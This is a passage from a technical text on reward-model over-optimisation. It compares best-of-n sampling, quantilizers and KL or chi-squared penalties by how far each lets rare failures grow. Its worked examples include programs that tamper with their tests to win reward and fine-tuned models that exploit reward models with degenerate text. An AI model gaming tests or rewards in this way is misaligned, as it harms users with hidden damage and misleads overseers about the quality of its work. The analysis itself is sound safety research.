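A fair comparison of best-of-n sampling with truncation needs settings that give the same average reward quantile. Among n + 1 random outputs, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the last one with probability n/(n + 1). This is also the average reward quantile under best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues call it the win rate and show that ties can only lower it. A quantilizer's outputs are spread evenly between the quantiles 1 − q and 1, so their average is 1 − q/2. Both averages equal 0.95 when n = 19 and q = 0.1.

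| | Best-of-19 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward quantile | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Largest density ratio | 19 | 10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Share of outputs from below the 90th percentile | 13.5% | 0 |
| Share of outputs from the top 1% | 17.4% | 10% |

Best-of-19 is closer to the base distribution on average than the quantilizer, as measured by KL divergence, because it still returns some middling outputs. It offsets these by drawing more heavily on the very top, where its density ratio is nearly twice the quantilizer's, so its worst case is worse.

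The pattern is similar at other settings. The two methods have equal averages when q = 2/(n + 1), which makes the quantilizer's largest ratio (n + 1)/2. As n grows, the largest ratio under best-of-n approaches twice the quantilizer's, while its KL divergence is lower by an amount that approaches 0.31 nats.

Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with truncation at a fixed score and concluded that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They care about KL divergence because a small value suggests the model has kept its general abilities, and their conclusion is reasonable for that purpose. Developers worried about a rare failure who don't know how the reward model ranks it should prefer the quantilizer, because the largest ratio of an output's new probability to its original probability limits the damage.

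If the two methods are matched on the worst case instead, n = 10 corresponds to q = 0.1, because both have a largest ratio of 10. The average reward quantile is 0.909 for best-of-n and 0.95 for the quantilizer. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that best-of-n cannot have the higher average when the largest ratios are equal.

### Where the failures rank

How much either method changes the failure rate depends on where the reward model ranks the failures. Suppose the base distribution fails once in 10,000 draws:

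| Where the failures rank | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the very top | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Just above the 90th percentile | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unrelated to reward | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Just below the 90th percentile | 1 in 2,600 | 0 |
| At the median | 1 in 512,000 | 0 |
| At the very bottom | 10^−40 | 0 |

Failures at the top of the reward distribution become ten times as common under both methods (very slightly less under best-of-10, because two of the ten draws are occasionally failures). If failures are unrelated to reward, they are spread evenly over the quantiles, where the density ratio averages 1, so neither method changes their rate. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) similarly notes that choosing answers by reward is no better than choosing at random when the reward is independent of correctness.

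If failures rank at the bottom, best-of-10 returns one only when all ten draws are failures, which has probability (1/10,000)^10, and the quantilizer never returns one. The methods differ most near the cut-off at the 90th percentile. Best-of-10 makes failures just below the cut-off almost four times as common, while the quantilizer removes them. Just above the cut-off, the quantilizer makes failures more common than best-of-10 does.

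The 10^−40 figure assumes that every draw for the prompt has the same small chance of failing, independently of the others, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 across all traffic might instead come from one prompt in 10,000 on which the model always fails. All ten draws for that prompt would then fail, and selection wouldn't help. The calculated reductions therefore don't carry over directly to mixed traffic. The upper limit does, because it holds for each prompt and therefore for the average.

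### Building a quantilizer from samples

Nobody can rank every possible output of a language model, so a practical quantilizer draws n outputs, keeps the k with the highest scores and returns one of these at random. The fraction k/n serves as q.

An output can come back from this procedure only if at most k − 1 of the other n − 1 draws beat it, and then the random pick has to land on it. The density ratio is therefore

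(n/k) × P(at most k − 1 of the other n − 1 draws score higher)

This never exceeds n/k, so the worst-case guarantee is exact for any batch size, with no allowance for sampling error. With k = 1 the formula reduces to the one for best-of-n, so best-of-10 is the crudest sampled quantilizer with q = 0.1.

Sampling error affects the cut-off. A batch of 100 might contain 15 outputs from the true top tenth, or only five. If it contains five, half of the ten outputs that the system keeps are from below the 90th percentile.

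| Method | Outputs drawn per answer | Largest density ratio | Average reward quantile | Answers from below the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 34.9% |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.946 | 11.9% |
| Random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.950 | 3.8% |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 19 | 0.950 | 13.5% |
| Draw until one passes a known cut-off | 10 on average | 10 | 0.950 | 0 |

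The share of answers from below the cut-off falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many draws. A service that picks from the top 10 of 100 must generate and score 100 answers for every one it returns, and its average quantile is less than four percentage points higher than that of best-of-10. If the only aim is an average quantile of 0.95, best-of-19 is enough, but its worst case is almost twice as bad.

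The method in the last row gives the full guarantee with the least computing. Beirami and colleagues call it rewind-and-repeat. The system draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the base distribution reaches the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average and samples exactly from that fraction. They find that it raises reward more than best-of-n for the same amount of computing. The number of draws varies, though, and with w = 0.1 about one answer in 100 takes more than 44.

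Rewind-and-repeat also requires the cut-off for each prompt. Developers could estimate it by drawing 1,000 outputs in advance and using the 100th-highest score. The fraction of the base distribution above that score would typically be between 9% and 11%, so the largest ratio would be between about 9 and 11. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the extra sampling is worthwhile only if the same prompt comes up many times. Using the same cut-off for all prompts would take less computation but be much riskier, because the ratio would be very large on hard prompts where very few outputs pass.

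Increasing n brings diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes about extra generations in general. Going from best-of-10 to best-of-20 raises the average quantile from 0.909 to 0.952, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995. Each doubling of n also doubles the upper limit on how often rare failures can occur. Huang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect reward model, true utility can fall when n is large.

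### Ties and noisy scores

When programs only pass or fail a set of tests, most draws tie with each other. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the exact density ratio when the system breaks ties at random. Let a be the probability that a draw from the base distribution scores strictly lower than y, and b the probability that it scores no higher. Then

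π(y)/π0(y) = (b^n − a^n)/(b − a)

Suppose again that 30% of programs pass. For a passing program, a = 0.7 and b = 1, so best-of-10 has a ratio of 3.24, and the ratio never exceeds 3.33, however large n is. A harmful program that passes therefore becomes at most 3.33 times as common, while the factor-n bound allows an increase of up to 10 times for best-of-10. Choi and colleagues note that ties at the top limit the KL divergence in the same way.

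Ties also weaken the protection against outputs at the bottom of the ranking. For a program that fails the tests, a = 0 and b = 0.7, which gives a ratio of 0.04. If one program in 10,000 is harmful and all harmful programs fail the tests, best-of-10 still returns a harmful program about four times in a million, because sometimes all ten draws fail and the system picks one of them. With a complete ranking that put harmful programs at the bottom, the probability was 10^−40.

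How the system breaks ties also matters. Returning the first passing program drawn is equivalent to choosing a passing program at random. If the system instead returns the shortest one, length acts as a second score, and the ratio for very short programs can again be as high as n.

A reward model can also be noisy, giving the same output different scores, as a language model does when it grades answers by sampling. Suppose 1% of scores are meaningless and put the output at a random quantile. Failures that should rank at the very bottom then get through about once in a million draws under both best-of-10 and the quantilizer. Failures that rank at the very top have a ratio of 9.91 instead of 10. So a little noise removes most of the protection against failures that the reward model scores low, and hardly helps with those it scores high.

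Errors that don't change from one scoring to the next are harder to deal with. Sriraman and Block measure them by how often the reward model and the true reward order two random outputs from the base distribution differently. They prove that, under this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate. The factor-n bound also applies to the error, so if the reward model misorders 1% of random pairs, it misorders at most 10% of pairs of a best-of-10 winner and a fresh draw.

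High accuracy on random pairs is reassuring about how a reward model ranks typical answers, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 draws, only about 0.02% of random pairs contain it. A reward model could therefore order 99.98% of pairs correctly and still always rank that failure at the top when it belongs at the bottom.

### Measured rates of harmful output as n grows

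Experiments have found that harmful outputs can become more or less common as n grows, as expected from the ranking table. Wachi and colleagues ran the most informative test. They took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, first removed answers it classified as unsafe. A reward model then selected the highest-scoring remaining answer, and a separate classifier assessed whether that answer was harmful.

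With the Beaver reward model, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same answers, filter and harm labels, the share instead fell to 6.8%.

Best-of-n sampling can select a harmful answer because every answer that passed the filter was harmful, or because the harmful answer outscored at least one safe answer. At n = 256, the first case made up 1.6% of selected answers under both reward models. The second made up 11.7% under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork, so the whole difference between the reward models came from how they ranked the same answers.

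Wachi and colleagues also tried a variant that limits how strongly selection can favour any of the accepted answers. With Beaver, its rate stayed closer to that of a random choice among those answers. With Skywork, its rate was 8.7%, worse than the 6.8% for plain best-of-n. Limiting selection makes both reductions and increases in harm smaller, so it is useful mainly when developers can't tell which kind of reward model they have.

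The rise under Beaver was a factor of about 1.5, far less than the bound permits. The same researchers also ran a simulation designed to favour the unsafe outputs. These made up about 2.5% of the outputs that passed the filter. Their true reward was much lower than that of the safe outputs, but their scores had errors five times as wide. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192.

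*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a larger increase than the Beaver experiment, on 1,000 prompts from a collection of film reviews. The number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, even though the average true reward improved. This count leaves out unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as bad. Selection makes those rarer, so the total number of unacceptable responses may have risen by less, or fallen.

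In both experiments, roughly one answer in ten was a failure before selection. A rate of 9.1% can grow by at most a factor of 11, whatever n is, while a rate of one in a million can grow by nearly a factor of 256 when n is 256. The measured increases are therefore a poor guide to how selection affects much rarer failures.

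## KL-regularised fine-tuning and heavy-tailed reward errors

Best-of-n sampling needs n draws for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the model once so that a single draw tends to score well. If developers trained for proxy reward alone, the model would drift towards whichever output the reward model scores highest, so they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 use the KL divergence for this. A KL penalty has no built-in limit on the factor by which an output's probability can increase, whereas a quantilizer limits that factor to 1/q and best-of-n limits it to n.

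### The optimal policy

Developers choose a weight β above zero and look for the policy that maximises

E_π[U] − β × KL(π, π0)

The solution multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales:

π*(y) = π0(y) × e^(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) × e^(U(y)/β)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives U(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

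E_π[U] − β × KL(π, π0) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, the *exponentially tilted* policy, is the only optimum as long as Z is finite. A large β keeps π* close to the base distribution, and as β approaches zero, π* approaches a policy that only maximises reward. In practice, training only approximates π*, because a network with a fixed architecture may not be able to represent it and training may stop before reaching it.

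### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times a likelihood, rescaled, gives a posterior probability. Here π0 is the prior and e^(U(y)/β) is the likelihood. For any two outputs,

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π0(y)/π0(y′)] × e^((U(y) − U(y′))/β)

In the Bradley–Terry model, e^(U(y) − U(y′)) is the odds that an annotator prefers y to y′. With β = 1, the policy therefore multiplies the base odds by the annotator's odds. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the base odds by the tenth power of the annotator's odds, as if ten annotators had judged the pair independently and all picked y. A reward gap of 1 then multiplies the base odds by 22,026 instead of 2.7.

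On this reading, a KL-regularised model stays varied and fluent because the prior still influences it. Training is also variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, because maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π, π*).

This reading is less reassuring for rare failures, because enough evidence overcomes any prior. If the odds against an output are a million to one, or 13.8 nats, a reward advantage of 1.38 cancels them when β = 0.1. Suppose all acceptable outputs have the same score, and failures score 1.38 higher but occur only once in a million draws before fine-tuning. The optimal policy then fails half the time, although an annotator with Bradley–Terry preferences would pick a failure over an acceptable output only 80% of the time.

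### The density ratio is bounded only if the reward is

The density ratio of the optimal policy is e^(U(y)/β)/Z. Since Z is the same for all outputs, the ratio has an upper limit only if the reward has one. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least e^(E_π0[U]/β), and therefore

largest density ratio ≤ e^((U_max − E_π0[U])/β)

With β = 0.1, a top score 1 above the base average allows a ratio of up to 22,026. To guarantee a ratio of at most 100, the top score must be no more than 0.46 above the average.

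In the programming example, one program in a million scores 20 by tampering with its tests and causes hidden harm of 10,000, while the others score between 2 and 10.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Harmful programs in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 3.82 | 3.81 | 1,000 |
| Tilted, β = 3 | 0.30 | 5.51 | 3.83 | 168,000 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.69 | 6.46 | −10.95 | 1,741,000 |
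| Tilted, β = 1 | 6.90 | 13.85 | −4,666 | 468,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 8.20 | 8.10 | 10,000 |

At β = 2, the tilted policy is closer to the base distribution than the quantilizer is and earns less proxy reward, but it writes 174 times as many harmful programs. This happens because tilting uses the size of a score, while the quantilizer uses only its rank. If the harmful program scored 10 instead of 20, tilting would make it about 12 times as common as in the base distribution, instead of 1,741 times.

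### What a KL budget allows on a rare event

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, so it matters what the KL divergence guarantees when the reward is unknown.

Let p be the base distribution's failure rate and a the policy's. Sorting all outputs into two groups, failures and the rest, discards information and so cannot increase the KL divergence. Hence

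KL(π, π0) ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

A policy that multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and the probability of every other output by another reaches equality. For a budget of K nats, the highest possible failure rate is therefore the value of a at which the right-hand side equals K. This rate is at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p), a bound that is usually close to the exact value.

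A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and best-of-271 has nearly the same. Their worst cases are nothing like the worst case over all policies with that KL divergence:

| Base failure rate | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-271 | Any policy within 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 2.7 in 10 million | 25% |
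| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | 18% |

Making the base model a thousand times safer makes best-of-n sampling and quantilization a thousand times safer too. Under a KL budget, the same improvement lowers the worst case only from 38% to 25%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the base rate. To guarantee the quantilizer's worst case of 1 in 10,000 from a base rate of one in a million, developers would have to limit the KL divergence to 0.00036 nats, which would allow almost no change to the model.

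The 38% failure rate is a worst case, but ordinary training can produce it. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy fails that often when failures score 1.33 above everything else. If failures score below everything else, the same training makes them rarer, and the two cases can't be told apart from the KL divergence alone.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

A rare event can have a large effect on the average reward if the reward there is large enough. Kwa and colleagues work out when this happens, in six theorems about an error X added to true utility V:

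| Theorem | Kind of optimisation | Tail | Result | Needs V and X independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any shift of a distribution of rewards | Heavy | Any average reward is possible at any KL divergence above zero | No |
| 2 | The same | Light | A limit on KL divergence also limits the average | No |
| 3 | Any language-model policy | Heavy | As in Theorem 1 | No |
| 4 | Optimal policy as β approaches zero | Light | True utility grows without limit | Yes |
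| 5 | Keeping only outputs with reward above t | Heavy error, lighter utility | True utility returns to the base average | Yes |
| 6 | The same | Error lighter than every exponential | True utility grows without limit | Yes |

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs the policy by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

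Take the Pareto tail P(X > t) = 1/t², and suppose that the reward consists of nothing but this error. The average reward is 2 under the base distribution, and the average among rewards above t is 2t. With c = 50:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.05 | 0.49 | 50,000 | 102 |
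| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0005 | 0.0072 | 5 million | 102 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 500 million | 102 |

The average reward is the same in each row, and the KL divergence falls towards zero. A limit of 100 on the density ratio rules out all three policies. The best policy under that limit is the quantilizer with q = 0.01, which keeps only outputs with rewards above 10 and has an average reward of 20.

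Theorem 2 covers light tails. Its proof requires the average of e^(sX) to be finite for some positive s, as it is for normal and exponential tails. For a standard normal error, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average error by at most √(2K). At 0.0072 nats the increase could be up to 0.12, compared with 100 for the Pareto error, and at 4.6 nats it could be up to about 3.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. It helps that adding a token to a text has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues use a single factor to scale up the probability of every complete text whose reward exceeds the threshold, and they scale down the probabilities of all the others. They then derive the next-token probabilities that generate this distribution. These form a valid token-by-token policy, though the theorem does not show that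 a given network could represent it or that training would find it.

Heavy tails also leave the penalised objective without a maximum. Its upper limit is β ln Z, and heavy tails make Z infinite for every β, so some other policy always does better, however heavily developers weight the penalty. A real model has a finite number of outputs, so Z is finite, but the few highest-scoring outputs may account for most of it.

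### No gain, or active harm

Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" can mislead, because the result is that training fails to raise average true utility above the base model's, not that it causes harm.

Suppose true utility V in the Pareto example is standard normal under the base distribution. By Theorem 2, a policy within 0.0072 nats of the base distribution can change the average of V by at most 0.12 in either direction, however V and X are related. The proxy reward rises by 100 while the answers stay about as good as before.

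A useless policy can become dangerous if its high-reward outputs also do hidden damage. Suppose that every output with a reward above 100,000 does damage of 10,000. Such outputs are so rare under the base distribution that the average damage per draw is one millionth. The policy in the table's second row produces them once in 2,000 draws, so its average damage is 5, and true utility falls by about that much. If the policy's density ratio to the base distribution were at most 100, the average damage could not exceed 0.0001.

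The policy does net harm when the increase in the failure rate, multiplied by the damage per failure, exceeds the utility it gains elsewhere. If the hidden damage is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, Theorem 1 applies to it, and a policy with almost no KL divergence from that distribution can cause arbitrarily large average damage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. In these clearer terms, "catastrophic" Goodhart is a weak form.

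### What independence adds

Theorems 4 to 6 are about how much true utility an optimised policy has, and they all assume that error and utility are independent.

Theorem 4 follows quickly from the independence of V and X. The factor e^((V + X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so the optimal policy tilts true utility exactly as it would if there were no error. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 1 raises average utility by 4 and average error by 1, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. True utility accounts for four-fifths of the gain in reward, and this share stays the same as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for light tails in general, but Z has to stay finite as β approaches zero. It does for normal tails, but an exponential tail makes Z infinite once β is small enough.

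Theorems 5 and 6 are about keeping only the outputs whose reward is at least t, with no KL penalty. This is quantile truncation, so both theorems also apply to a quantilizer as q approaches zero.

The outcome depends on how much a good output's utility helps it pass the threshold. An output with utility v passes if its error is at least t − v, so it passes P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) times as often as an output with zero utility. With the Pareto error, t = 1,000 and v = 10, this ratio is 1.02, so the better output is only 2% more likely to pass. With a standard normal error, t = 10 and v = 1, the ratio is about 15,000.

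The proof of Theorem 5 divides the possible values of V into four ranges. In the middle range, the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of V. Very negative values of V are rare even before selection. Outputs that pass because V and X are both fairly large are also rare, since with heavy tails one huge value is more likely than two moderately large ones. Values of V close to or above t are rarer still, because the theorem assumes that V has a much lighter tail than X. It also assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. In the limit, only the middle range matters, and the average of V there is the base average.

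If V is standard normal and X has the Pareto tail, keeping the top 1% of outputs raises average utility by about 0.2, but keeping the top 1 in 10,000 raises it by about 0.02. The smaller q therefore gives a smaller gain and also raises the limit on harm, 1/q, from 100 to 10,000.

### Errors that depend on utility

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plausible assumptions weaker than independence are not enough. Let V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise let it be zero. The proxy is unbiased at every level of utility, its errors are light-tailed, and it is perfectly accurate for the best outputs. But a very high reward is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent one. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0. It should be 1, because selection among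 the mediocre outputs increasingly favours those near the top of the range. Their point that utility no longer grows without limit still holds.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two kinds of dependence. In the first, utility and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the variance of V is larger than that of X. The average utility of outputs with a reward above a high threshold m is then approximately

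m × (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

With variances of 4 and 1, this is 0.8m when c is zero, 0.71m when c is 1, and m when c is −1. Utility keeps rising with the threshold in all three cases, even though the correlation between reward and utility among the selected outputs falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

Without the condition on the variances, the same formula holds for jointly normal variables as long as the reward varies, but average utility can be negative. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, average utility is −0.25m, so each extra unit of proxy reward lowers true utility by a quarter of a unit on average. Light tails therefore do not protect against a reward model whose errors are large and tend to favour bad outputs.

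The second case has a heavy-tailed error. True utility is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low-utility outputs tend to have much larger errors. As the reward threshold rises, the average utility of outputs above it falls towards 0. This is strong Goodhart in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. With an error tail of 1/t², outputs with a reward above 100 have an average utility of only about 0.0001.

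For a small fixed fraction q of outputs kept, average utility in this example is approximately q whatever the shape of the error tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress the surprising result that utility falls faster when the tail is lighter. This is true at a fixed threshold, because fewer outputs pass it when the tail is lighter. The dependence between error and utility causes the loss of utility, and the thickness of the tail only determines the threshold at which the loss appears.

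### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, which is the sum of the true utility and the error. They regard a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if a heavy-tailed utility cancelled it out.

The tests covered two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The results on the Llama texts are more informative, because random tokens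 are nothing like a sensible base distribution.

A sample of 16,000 usually contains no event with a probability of one in a million, so it gives little information about the extreme tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimisation method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for ordinary Llama texts, but had a log-probability of −1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Truncation could gain far more for the same KL divergence. In the Pareto example, by contrast, the enormous rewards had small base probabilities, but not nearly this small.

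The search covered a tiny part of a space with more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out heavy tails. They also find their result puzzling because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that strong optimisation of small reward models reduces true utility, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because high-error outputs have features that people dislike.

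Later work suggests similar results for newer reward models, but includes little direct measurement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes a normal upper tail.

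Zhang and colleagues did find heavier tails when training exploited a newer reward model from the Skywork series. The model being trained learned to produce nonsensical token sequences with abnormally high scores, and the upper tail of its rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. This doesn't establish that the rewards were heavy-tailed, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one. They also measured rewards during an attack, while the theorems concern rewards under the base distribution. The result does show that light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee light tails on the texts that training might reach.

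### Experiments with heavy tails added

Real reward models gave no clear example, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N sampling. They drew utility and error independently from known distributions and raised N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. The standard deviation was 2 for utility and usually 1 for error, so most of the variation in reward came from utility.

With a normally distributed error, the selected output's utility rose steadily with N. The experiments also covered three moderately heavy-tailed errors, each with two distributions of utility. In five of these six combinations, utility rose at first and began to fall at an N of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With an extremely heavy-tailed error (the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite), selection produced no clear gain at any N.

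The other experiment used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to fine-tune Pythia 1B. A reward model served as the true utility, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" too often. Later, its answers were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

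This shows that the failure can happen with an ordinary training algorithm and a KL penalty in place. It is not evidence of how often the failure happens, because the bonus was artificial and, as Kwa and colleagues point out, clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

Kwa and colleagues are similarly cautious about the theorems, because training may not find the policies with high reward and almost no KL divergence that exist under heavy tails. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both become very large, which might allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target. If a model can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are, it can raise reward a great deal by making rare exploits more extreme. It can stay within the target by lowering the quality of its normal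 answers, which reduces reward only slightly by comparison.

Clipping is an easy way to bound the reward, which avoids the unlimited gains in Theorem 1. It is less suitable when the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if they received the same reward as moderate ones. A bounded reward can still allow a very large density ratio, since the bound on that ratio is 22,026 for a reward lead of 1.

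### Penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a ratio of five million counts as only 15.4. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as half of the average density ratio under the policy, minus one half. In the Pareto example, the policy that uses 0.0072 nats has an average density ratio of about 2,500, while the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has one of 100. The first policy is therefore hundreds of times closer to the base distribution than the quantilizer is in KL divergence, but much further away in chi-squared divergence.

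With a chi-squared penalty of weight β, the optimal density ratio is

π(y)/π0(y) = max(0, 1 + (U(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially, and it is zero for outputs with low enough rewards, as in truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) for a KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026.

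In the programming example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 1 gives an average proxy reward of 6.50 and about 16,400 harmful programs per billion. The KL penalty with β = 2 gives nearly the same reward, 6.46, and more than a hundred times as many harmful programs.

The average density ratio also limits how far a reward model's errors can grow. If C is the average ratio, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

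E_π|U − V| ≤ √(C × E_π0[(U − V)²])

A reward model with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1 on the base distribution has an average error of at most 1 under a policy with an average density ratio of C = 100. Huang and colleagues use this property to prove that their training method can compete with any policy with a small average density ratio, given enough preference data. The proof assumes bounded rewards. Their method is a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

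In the Rényi family, chi-squared divergence corresponds to order 2, between KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For a Rényi divergence D of order α above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

π(B) ≤ (e^D × π0(B))^((α − 1)/α)

With a budget of 4.6 nats and a base failure rate of one in a million, the guarantee improves quickly as the order rises:

| Order of the divergence | Highest possible failure rate |
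|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 38% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1% |
| 10 | 0.025% |
| Infinity (largest density ratio) | 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite when the tail shrinks at least as fast as an exponential of some power of the reward, even a small power. They obtain a similar limit for best-of-n. The Pareto tail is heavier and has infinite variance, so a chi-squared limit still allows an infinite average reward, though a Rényi limit of any order above 2 prevents it. A finite average proxy reward also doesn't guarantee good outputs. In Kwa and colleagues' simulation, best-of-n lost true utility even though its density ratio never exceeded n.

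Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalties by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true utility. To create heavier tails, they raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. Under the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off. Part of this stability may come from stronger regularisation, because all the runs used the same β and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

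Stricter penalties also limit good outputs that the base model rarely produces. With an average density ratio of 100, a kind of output that the base model produces once in a million draws can make up at most about 1% of the policy's outputs, even if it is the correct answer to a hard problem. A KL penalty lets training make such an answer common, for the same reason that it lets a rare failure become common. All of these penalties measure distance from π0, so none helps if the base model poorly imitates the people it was meant to copy.

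## Over-selection with an imperfect reward model

Drawing more candidates never lowers the winner's average proxy reward, but it can lower the winner's true utility. Researchers studying this problem mostly look for the n, or the gentler selection rule, that gives the highest average true utility. That choice can be wrong for developers who also have to keep rare failures below some limit, because a failure can be too rare to noticeably affect the average.

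### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and the reward model adds an independent normal error to each score, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the winning score is too high by 1.54 on average, because it has the largest of the ten errors. With 100 answers, it is too high by 2.51 on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

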